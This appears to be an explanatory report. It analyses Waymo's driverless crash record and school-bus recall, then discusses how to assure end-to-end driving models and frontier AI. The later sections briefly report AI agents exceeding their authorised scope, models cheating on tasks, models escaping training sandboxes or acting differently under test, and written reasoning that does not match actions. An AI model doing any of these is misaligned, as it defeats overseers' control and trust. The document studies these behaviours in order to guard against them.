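Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They drove 92.1 million of these in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. The company estimates that its cars had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than average drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It also estimates that they had 82% fewer crashes that inflated an airbag and 82% fewer that injured anyone.

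The 95% figure is based on three crashes, where average drivers would have had about 58. Allowing for chance, the true reduction could be from about 85% to 99%. The crash count may also rise, because Waymo classes a crash as serious only after it obtains the police report.

Injury crashes are common enough to break down by type.

| Type of injury crash | Average drivers over the same miles | Waymo |
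|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 |
| Front to rear | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 |
| All types, including others | About 1,020 | About 180 |

Rear-end crashes fell least and make up nearly half of Waymo's total, but the other driver usually seems to have caused them. For Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, a journalist read Waymo's reports of 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Fault was mixed or unclear in four.

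Waymo's own mistakes mostly involved stopping in the wrong place. In October 2025, a routing error sent a car that was not cleared for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. Two minutes later, an SUV steering around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes crashes like this one, in which nothing touches the Waymo car, because police data on human drivers exclude them too.

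### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

A human benchmark estimates how often human drivers would crash over the same roads and distance. Waymo starts with police records of crashes involving passenger vehicles, excludes freeways, and divides by state estimates of the miles people drive on the same kinds of road. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide. There has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. If analysts counted crashes for people but crashed vehicles for the driverless fleet, a driverless car that got hit after 100 miles would seem twice as dangerous as those two drivers, even though it did no worse.

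Waymo then corrects for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo divides the recorded rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not correct the figures for serious injuries or airbag deployments, although some of those crashes probably go unreported too.

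The last correction is for location. Suppose people have six injury crashes per million miles in the city centre and two in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving in the centre. Their average across the city is 2.8. If a robotaxi fleet does 70% of its driving in the centre, people driving the same mix of streets would average 4.8. A fleet with one injury crash per million miles has 79% fewer per mile than people on the same mix of streets, but only 64% fewer than the average for people across the city.

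Waymo's researchers have published the method in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. In a 2025 paper in that journal, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues applied it to 56.7 million miles and sorted the crashes into 11 types. The largest improvement was at junctions, as in the table above. Peer reviewers do not normally audit the underlying crash reports, but anyone can download Waymo's mileage and list of crashes and repeat the calculation.

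### Comparisons by insurers and independent researchers

Insurance claims offer a check that does not depend on police reports. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, studied 25.3 million driverless miles. Jang reports that the cars led to nine claims for property damage and two for injuries, 88% and 92% fewer than for human drivers in the same areas. Human drivers would have had about 75 property damage claims and 25 injury claims over the same distance. Compared with people driving recent models, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Claims against Waymo's liability cover reflect fault better than crash counts do. But the injury figure rests on only two claims, and Waymo employees helped write the study.

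The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison in a preprint, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). To account for under-reporting, the researchers left the human total unchanged and removed minor crashes from the driverless one. They read company reports of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and kept the 159 that they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo cars without a driver were involved in 64 of these over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 crashes per million miles. This was 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas.

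The result depends heavily on the researchers' judgement about which crashes to count. Waymo's rate would have been about 83% higher than the human one if they had counted all 372 driverless Waymo crashes, most of them trivial, and 88% lower if they had counted only the 25 they were sure about. They included 39 doubtful cases to avoid understating Waymo's crash rate.

IIHS's readers also had to rely on crash descriptions that the companies wrote. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) shows how such descriptions can mislead. Jang had a language model read them and determine which vehicle hit the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car hit the other vehicle, but the model identified it as the striking car in only seven. IIHS's human readers may have done better, but they worked from the same kind of text.

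Jang's main comparison uses each crash type's share of all crashes, which requires no mileage data, so it covers every American operator. Crashes in which a car turns left across the path of an oncoming vehicle made up less than half as large a share of driverless crashes as of human ones. In rear-end crashes above a set severity, the driverless car hit the vehicle ahead about once for every eight times that another vehicle hit it. For human drivers, the two are equally common. These results support the view that driverless cars seldom run into others, but they cannot show that driverless cars crash less often. If other drivers started rear-ending them twice as often, every other crash type's share would fall even if those crashes were just as frequent as before.

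### Which roads and which people?

The choice of roads matters most in San Francisco. IIHS found that Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, based on two crashes. Waymo claims a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco, but the reduction is 76% by IIHS's figures, based on about five crashes.

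In Phoenix, Waymo's human benchmark for injury crashes, without the correction for under-reporting, is 1.33 per million miles, the same as IIHS's. In San Francisco, Waymo's is 4.56 and IIHS's is 1.27. Much of this difference probably comes from location, because IIHS averaged over the whole urban area, while Waymo gave more weight to the streets where its cars drive most. Waymo's approach is fairer in principle, but it relies on an adjustment that few readers can easily check. Waymo's injury crash rate is well below even IIHS's lower benchmark.

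Neither comparison applies to roads the cars have not driven. According to Quartz (2026), the cars use only urban roads mapped in advance, and none of the cities in Waymo's comparison gets much snow.

Both benchmarks also describe average drivers. Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive. If such drivers crash half as often as average, Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would shrink to 64%, and IIHS's 68% reduction in all crashes would shrink to 36%.

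Part of the reduction in injuries is due to empty cars rather than safer driving. The Waymo was empty in 31 of IIHS's 64 crashes, so there were fewer people to injure. Jang calculates that empty cars account for about 42% of the difference in how often driverless and human crashes cause injuries. Empty cars still benefit public safety, unless they add traffic. But occupancy doesn't affect whether an airbag inflates, and Waymo's reduction in airbag crashes is just as large as its reduction in injuries.

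Critics also point to city totals. Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Is Not In The 'Vision Zero' Toolbox* (2026) reports that traffic injuries in San Francisco rose from 2,896 in 2023 to 2,907 in 2025, and deaths from 26 to 27. These totals are a poor test of Waymo because its cars drove so little of the traffic, about one mile for every 4,400 that people drove in IIHS's data. Even a much larger fleet could have avoided every crash without visibly changing a city's total. But the totals show that robotaxis have not yet made San Francisco's streets much safer overall.

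### What the record shows about deaths

Zipper (2026) argued in January 2026, in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, that the question remained open, and for deaths it still is. At the national rate of 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, average driving over Waymo's 271 million miles would lead to three or four deaths. IIHS's data are a closer comparison because they cover Waymo's areas and exclude freeways. Over about 222 billion miles, 4,895 human drivers were in fatal crashes, whether or not they were at fault. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over the distance Waymo drove.

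Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* reports that Waymo cars had been involved in three fatal crashes by late August 2026, and it attributes none of them to the Waymo.

- **San Francisco, January 2025.** A human driver hit an empty Waymo from behind in stationary traffic. NBC Bay Area called it the first fatal crash involving a driverless car.
- **Tempe, September 2025.** A motorcyclist hit the rear corner of a Waymo that was slowing to turn, and fell into the road. According to Waymo's report to regulators, which Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces, the car was giving way to a pedestrian.
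- **Dallas, August 2026.** An SUV hit a man who had walked into the road. Police said that he fell into the next lane and a Waymo then hit him. Waymo told CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* that he struck the left rear of its car, which had slowed to about 5 mph.

Two of these crashes fall within the 271 million miles. If Waymo's cars were in fatal crashes as often as average drivers, they would have a 6% chance of being in two or fewer. The record is therefore evidence of fewer deaths, but not proof. By Waymo's definition, both crashes should also be among its three serious ones, whereas only about a tenth of human drivers' serious crashes would be fatal. A 95% reduction in serious crashes therefore does not necessarily mean an equal reduction in deaths.

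If only deaths that the cars caused are counted, the total so far is zero. By the rule of three, that supports a rate below about 1.1 per 100 million miles, only slightly lower than the national death rate from all causes. The total also combines many versions of the software. Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. It points instead to a simulation of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but it depends on how well the simulation represents the crashes.

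### What other companies publish

Only Waymo publishes enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate. Other American operators must report crashes to NHTSA, but no national rule requires them to report how far they drive. Between August 2025 and mid-March 2026, Zoox reported five crashes with injuries and the shuttle company May Mobility reported two, according to Understanding AI. In one of May Mobility's crashes, the safety driver had fallen asleep, and his hand on the steering wheel prevented the car from steering. Waymo had far more crashes than either company, but it also drove far more miles, so the counts do not show which cars are safer.

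Tesla reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none in the following months. It redacts its crash descriptions, so outsiders cannot judge what happened or who was at fault.

Baidu's Apollo Go, the Chinese robotaxi service, said in February 2026 that it had driven more than 118 million miles without a driver. That would be enough to measure the rate of injury crashes, but the Chinese government does not publish crash data. Steven Shladover, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Understanding AI that censors remove posts about problems with automated vehicles. In April 2026, Apollo Go cars stopped across Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed.

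IIHS president David Harkey says in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) that current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion. IIHS researchers want operators to report their mileage by month and place.

### The school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. From May to November 2025, Waymo cars drove past such buses six times in Atlanta, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). In Austin, the school district documented 19 cases in the first months of the school year. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that in one of them, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. A television station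 showed a video of a Waymo driving around a bus in September, and NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October.

Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars are designed not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. In mid-September, Waymo widely deployed new software that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After the update, a car that had stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to get out of the way.

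Waymo installed a fix in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall on 10 December. Its chief safety officer told KSAT (*Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025) that the cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. The recalled fault does not explain every case of a car not stopping for a school bus, because Waymo dates the first case it caused to 22 September, and Atlanta's schools had reported cases since May.

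At 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car passed a school bus that was picking up students on an undivided road in Austin. The school district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road at the start and end of the school day, including from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. The empty car came from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

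In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 cars into whether the recall had fixed the problem. Most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo completed the correction. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. That is weak evidence of a lasting fix, because schools close for much of the summer and police do not issue a citation for every violation. They issued none in the first case that Waymo traced to the fault.

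### Why the crash totals stayed low

Illegally passing a school bus seldom causes a crash, because a child has to step into the car's path and the car has to fail to stop. Waymo says its cars could still detect and avoid people while passing the buses, and that no collisions resulted. If one pass in 1,000 ended with the car hitting a child, the 25 cases the two districts documented would add an expected 0.025 injury crashes to Waymo's total of about 180. An analyst who saw only the crash data could not have noticed the problem, but a count of illegal passes revealed it within weeks.

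Koopman and Widen had warned of this situation, in which a good average record hides careless driving. Even if Waymo's comparison with human drivers is correct, it does not show that its cars drive carefully. The five drivers in Austin show that people break this rule too, but a competent and careful driver would have waited. Nobody outside Waymo can check the comparison, because the company has not published how many stopped buses its cars encountered.

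The law on school buses is clear, but the car was also instructed to keep out of the way of priority vehicles. The two instructions caused this behaviour only after a change to the prediction software made the car treat itself as an obstacle to the bus. Developers who tested each instruction separately could have missed the conflict. Waymo's correction deals with this specification problem by giving priority to staying stopped, but it cannot ensure that the car or the remote assistant recognises the bus's signals every time. The mistake in January was a reliability problem, in which the remote assistant, who was there to resolve the car's uncertainty, caused it to break the law.

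### The child in Santa Monica

In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica during morning drop-off. Teoh and colleagues report that the child was nine and had minor injuries. NHTSA and the NTSB both opened investigations. Waymo says that the car braked from 17 to 6 mph before the impact, and that a human driver could not have slowed as much.

That is plausible if the comparison starts when the child appeared. If the car braked at 8 m/s², it would have covered about 3.2 metres while slowing from 17 to 6 mph. A driver who braked just as hard from the same speed, but a quarter of a second later, would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

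But a careful driver might already have been going more slowly. The speed limit was 25 mph, but according to Understanding AI the collision happened just 40 feet from a zone where it was 15. For the same braking, the distance a car needs to slow down is proportional to the difference between the squares of its starting and final speeds. The Waymo slowed from 17 to 6 mph before reaching the child, and 17² − 6² is 253. Stopping from 15 mph takes less distance, because 15² is 225. A car travelling at 15 mph that braked equally hard from the same point would therefore have stopped just before reaching the child.

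## Does the approach carry over to general-purpose models?

Most of the methods described so far assume that engineers can divide a driving system into parts. In a conventional design, perception software turns sensor data into a list of objects, prediction software estimates where each one will go, and planning software chooses a path. After the Tempe crash, investigators could reconstruct how Uber's software had classified Elaine Herzberg and where it had expected her to go, because the software produced these results separately.

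An end-to-end driving model replaces the separate parts with a single network that turns sensor data into a path. A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a newer variant. Its developers usually start with a network trained on images and text, then train it to drive. Before the VLA model outputs a path, it writes a description of the scene or a reason for its next move. Some also accept instructions from a passenger.

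### What assurance loses

By Salay and colleagues' calculation, a perception network can miss a stationary vehicle in about 5.4% of frames and still cause no more than one crash in a million approaches. Testers can check a miss rate of that size with a few thousand images. If a network outputs only a path, they have no misses to count and must measure crashes directly, which by the rule of three takes three million approaches without a crash. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is also harder to apply, because its formula needs the positions and speeds of other road users, which an end-to-end network does not have to output. Japan warned the UN drafting group that mistakes in end-to-end networks are also harder to trace, and *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) confirms this.

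Some end-to-end models still produce intermediate results. The model used to test *Synergistic Simplex* also outputs obstacle detections and lane estimates, which the researchers passed to a separate safety layer. A monitor can use such results to check what the network has detected, but they do not prove that the planned path takes a detected obstacle into account, because a network can compute the two separately, using the same internal data.

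Developers can also organise the safety case by phase of development (requirements, testing and use) instead of by component, as Chen and colleagues do for an end-to-end car. This gives each piece of evidence a place in the case, but it does not restore the separate tests of perception and prediction.

The published evidence for end-to-end driving consists mainly of benchmark scores, as *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) acknowledges. The paper predicts that practical systems will need runtime monitors around the learned planner. *DriveSafer* (2026) illustrates why a good average is not enough. Its method scored 90.3 out of 100 on a standard benchmark and cut catastrophic failures (scenes that scored zero) by 48%, which left about half of them.

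### What may be gained in rare scenes

A conventional perception system sorts objects into a fixed list of classes, and a mattress falling off a lorry may fit none of them. Text and images from outside driving probably include mattresses, so a network trained on that data might avoid one without any examples from the road. That would leave fewer rare situations that the network could learn to handle only from driving data.

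The evidence for this is still thin, and a model may lose some of its general knowledge when it is trained to drive. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 7,285 questions about causes in real street scenes, such as whether the car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red. Four driving models scored between 2 and 34 percentage points lower than general models that share their underlying language model.

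Alpamayo-1.5, a driving model from Nvidia, had the largest drop, scoring 37% compared with 71% for its general counterpart and about 46% for random guessing. The below-chance score suggests that part of the drop comes from how the model answers, since the researchers counted unusable answers as wrong. The questions mostly concern ordinary streets in Boston and Singapore, so they do not directly measure performance in rare scenes. But a developer who wants to rely on a general model's knowledge of unusual objects has to test for that knowledge again after training the model to drive.

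### Instructions from the passenger

Language input also adds hazards. A passenger may tell the car to reverse without noticing a child behind it. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for arguing that a car handles such instructions safely, and applies it to SimLingo, a camera-based research model that drives in the CARLA simulator.

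They listed nine driving situations, including intersections, lane changes, overtaking and reversing, and worked out what a dangerous instruction could cause in each. They also described what should happen after a safe instruction, which conventional hazard analysis would leave out. They used the results to write two reusable argument templates, called safety case patterns. One is for arguing that the car rejects dangerous instructions, and the other is for arguing that it accepts suitable ones. The safety case needs both, because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first template but be useless.

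The patterns give developers specific claims to test in each situation, but the evidence comes from the system's existing documents. The top claim, that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use, applies only in the simulator. Yu and colleagues leave ambiguous and deliberately misleading instructions, and conflicts between inputs, to future work. One of their reasons for accepting safe instructions is that SimLingo would otherwise collect too many penalty points, which affects its simulator score but not anyone's safety.

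They also find that an instruction's safety depends heavily on context, so someone has to label instructions as safe or dangerous in each situation. "Overtake the cyclist" may be safe now and dangerous two seconds later, when an oncoming car appears. To label every instruction correctly, a program would have to judge whether the manoeuvre itself was safe, which is a large part of the driving task. The rule for rejecting instructions therefore has the same specification problem.

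### Does the stated reasoning match the driving?

A VLA model's written reasons could replace some of the lost intermediate results if they showed why the car chose its path. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested this on four models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They rewrote a model's reasoning to state a different decision, such as moving right instead of left, then had the model compute a new path from the altered text and measured how far the path moved on average. They subtracted the shift caused by a paraphrase with the same meaning, so that only the change in meaning counted. For comparison, they also blanked the cameras.

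The table gives the results for three of the models on recorded driving events.

| Model | Shift when the text states a different decision | Shift when the text is deleted | Shift when the cameras are blanked | Path ends on the side stated in the original text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.26 m | 0.67 m | 2.58 m | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.48 m | 0.22 m | 3.24 m | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.64 m | 0.01 m | 3.28 m | 71 of 155 |

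A small shift is not necessarily a fault. If the text wrongly states that the road is clear, a car that relies on its cameras is safer than one that follows the text. But a small shift also means that the text has little influence on the path, so an assessor can't treat it as the reason for the car's behaviour.

AutoVLA's path usually ended on the side given in its text, but deleting the text changed the path more than changing the text's meaning did. The text and path probably agree because both depend on the same images and navigation instructions. Alpamayo-1.5 responded most to changes in meaning, but its path ended on the side given in its text less than half the time. Comparing the two sides is a crude measure, because a car can move left around a parked truck and then follow a bend to the right.

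Manalu and colleagues also erased from the camera images objects that the models had named. The new text consistently stopped mentioning the erased object, but the new path did not always carry out the manoeuvre the text described. An assessor who read only the text would have thought the model had responded correctly.

Chembu and colleagues found almost no correlation between how well the 13 models answered questions about causes and how accurately they predicted the car's path. With so few models, a moderate correlation in either direction remains possible. Still, good answers about a scene are poor evidence of good driving until someone shows that models that answer better also drive better.

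Further training can also improve the driving without improving the explanations. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) cites a human evaluation of Alpamayo models in which reinforcement learning often produced better paths while the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. A runtime monitor could compare the reasoning with the path and slow the car when they don't match. It would first have to translate a phrase such as "yield to the cyclist" into positions on the road, because the path is a list of points.

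### What driving has and other work lacks

General-purpose models can write software, summarise medical records and operate other programs. A hospital might want to use one to read patients' records and propose drug doses. Like end-to-end driving models, these models have no separate parts for engineers to test. Their tasks also lack much of what makes driving measurable.

A car's operational design domain lists roads, speeds and weather. The hospital can limit the model's task to doses, but the records may contain any text, including sentences written to manipulate the model. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that traditional safety cases rely on clear boundaries, stable designs and known failure modes, which modern AI systems lack. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. The hospital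 may also have no control over the supplier's updates to the model. In several tests in 2026, AI agents acted outside the scope their developers had authorised.

Driving also has a human benchmark, although people dispute the details. But the hospital may not know how often its doctors choose a wrong dose, because colleagues correct many mistakes before anyone records them. Lee and colleagues point out that developers often compare an AI system with a human or automated process that nobody formally certified. Showing that the model is no worse than the old process is useful only if someone has measured how safe it was.

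General-purpose models also lack an agreed measure of exposure comparable to miles driven. Suppose a supplier reports one serious error per million messages. That is one error per million tasks if each task takes one message, but one per 5,000 tasks if an agent exchanges 200 messages with other programs during each task. METR measures tasks by how long they take a person, which helps compare their difficulty but not the harm a mistake could cause. A wrong dose can also go unnoticed more easily than a serious crash.

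A car can often stop safely, although Cruise and Waymo showed that choosing when and where to stop can be difficult. A model that only proposes doses can do the equivalent by giving no answer and calling a doctor. But when a monitor stops an agent that enters prescriptions itself, the agent may have cancelled the old drug without yet ordering the new one, leaving the patient with neither. Its designers therefore need a safe fallback for each stage of the task, including after actions that cannot be undone, such as giving an injection.

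### What developers propose instead

Proposals to adapt safety cases to the most capable models, often called frontier models, predate the incidents of 2026. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why they consider such a system safe enough to develop or deploy. Feakins, Habli and Morgan describe the debate as still at an early stage in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

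Lee and colleagues offer templates for recurring problems, such as updating a model or judging one when nobody has a reliable correct answer. They also distinguish kinds of claims. In an inability argument, a developer claims that a model cannot perform a certain harmful task. This argument has little use in driving, because a car can obviously cause a fatal crash. A model may also fail a test only because the testers did not find the right prompt, and fine-tuning or access to better tools could later give it the ability. If a model does have the ability, the developer has to argue that safeguards will prevent the ability from being used.

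OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they would be difficult to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

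Under the guidelines described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three*, developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating on tasks, test whether models can escape from the isolated computers on which they train, and keep records that a model cannot alter. A live monitor should alert staff and automatically pause a run before it causes harm. The guidelines cover only this kind of training, not use by employees or customers. Pausing a training run is also easier than stopping a model that a hospital depends on.

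In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described how a model moves from isolated research to use by employees and then to outside users, with a safety review before each step. During research, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it can't yet be confident that the model will behave as intended. As the model gains access to more systems, OpenAI relies more on the model's behaviour and on controls built into the product.

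These monitors read a model's written reasoning as well as its actions, and the company tests how well they can detect unsafe behaviour from both. That test is necessary because, as the driving experiments show, a model can give a plausible explanation that had little influence on its action. The experiments involved different models, so they do not show that reasoning is equally unreliable in OpenAI's.

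### Approve only bounded uses

Regulators could approve only particular uses of a general-purpose model, not the model itself. The hospital might get approval for a system that proposes doses of ten common drugs to adults, with a pharmacist checking each one. Assessors could then specify correct answers and measure errors, much as they did for retinopathy screening. This approach has the best record because it keeps the conditions that made the first approvals possible.

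The amount of testing needed grows with the number of uses. By the rule of three, testers need 3,000 cases without an error to support an error rate below one in 1,000. If the hospital wants 40 separate uses, it needs 120,000 cases, and it may have to repeat the tests whenever the supplier updates the model. Many organisations would want a general model because they cannot list every use in advance.

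Approving a model for only one use does not limit what the model can do. Software around the model can block some actions, but a hospital needs evidence that those blocks work. An approval for hospital use would not cover harm the model causes during training or inside the company that develops it.

### Approve by safety case and staged release

Developers of general-purpose models can learn from experience by releasing them in stages, as robotaxi companies do. Those companies usually start with a safety driver in a limited area, then remove the driver and add more streets. A model developer can begin with isolated tests and a few users, and expand only if the evidence supports the next step. Regulators would not need a complete list of uses, and the developer could correct mistakes before they affected millions of people.

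But a small release can't reveal very rare failures. Suppose 1,000 users each give a model 20 tasks a day for 30 days, and reviewers find no serious failure in the 600,000 tasks. By the rule of three, the failure rate is probably below one in 200,000. If ten million people then use the model equally often, there could still be almost 1,000 serious failures a day. The later users may also give it different tasks, which would weaken the conclusion further.

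A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI's guidelines recommend tracking this and setting thresholds at which training must stop. In November 2026, Anthropic said that tests using a single request may miss harmful behaviour that appears only as a conversation develops, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

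According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI proposed in December that companies should prove their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to cross a capability threshold. The thresholds would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity figures from different laboratories are hard to compare and that perplexity does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published values because they come from its internal code.

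The arrangement depends on who reviews the case. Business Standard reports that the companies developing the models still do much of the testing internally. OpenAI's reviews may involve an internal advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board. The Nimrod inquiry showed that even an outside adviser adds little assurance without checking the evidence. An internal reviewer may also have a commercial reason to approve the next stage.

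### Require mathematical guarantees

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a more demanding standard with three components. A world model describes how the AI system could affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. For the taxiing aircraft described earlier, the world model would cover the aircraft's movement and camera images, and the specification would require it to stay within 2 metres of the centre line.

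A guarantee can cover situations that nobody has tested. This matters most when a single failure would be catastrophic, because developers cannot wait for several disasters to estimate how often they occur. Dalrymple and colleagues require only that the world model include all effects relevant to the specification, and they suggest overestimating the possible effects where feasible.

The usual objection is that the world model and the specification are the hard part. Even a perfect verifier would leave

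probability of harm ≤ ε + probability that the world model is wrong + probability that the specification omits the harm

where ε is the failure probability that the verifier allows. If ε is one in a billion but there is a one in 1,000 chance that the world model leaves out something important, the proof supports a limit of only about one in 1,000. For the hospital, the world model would have to predict how patients respond to drugs and how staff respond to the model's advice. The specification would have to define harm for patients with different illnesses and wishes.

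Learning the world model from data does not remove the difficulty. Yu's (2026) review, *Towards Safe World Models*, concludes that accurate predictions alone do not make a world model safe, because errors can also enter through observations, memory, planning and later updates. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) is more optimistic. It proposes that agents learn models in a form that a verifier can analyse, and cites methods that measure how much accuracy the simplified model loses. These measurements would help, but they apply to the conditions in which the agent collected its data, and a new drug or an unusual patient may fall outside them.

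For now, guarantees are most practical for a small part of a system. Engineers could prove that a program between a model and a hospital's prescription system blocks every dose above the drug's fixed limit. The proof would hold however the model behaved, as long as every prescription passed through that program. The program would not prevent the model from choosing the wrong drug at a permitted dose.
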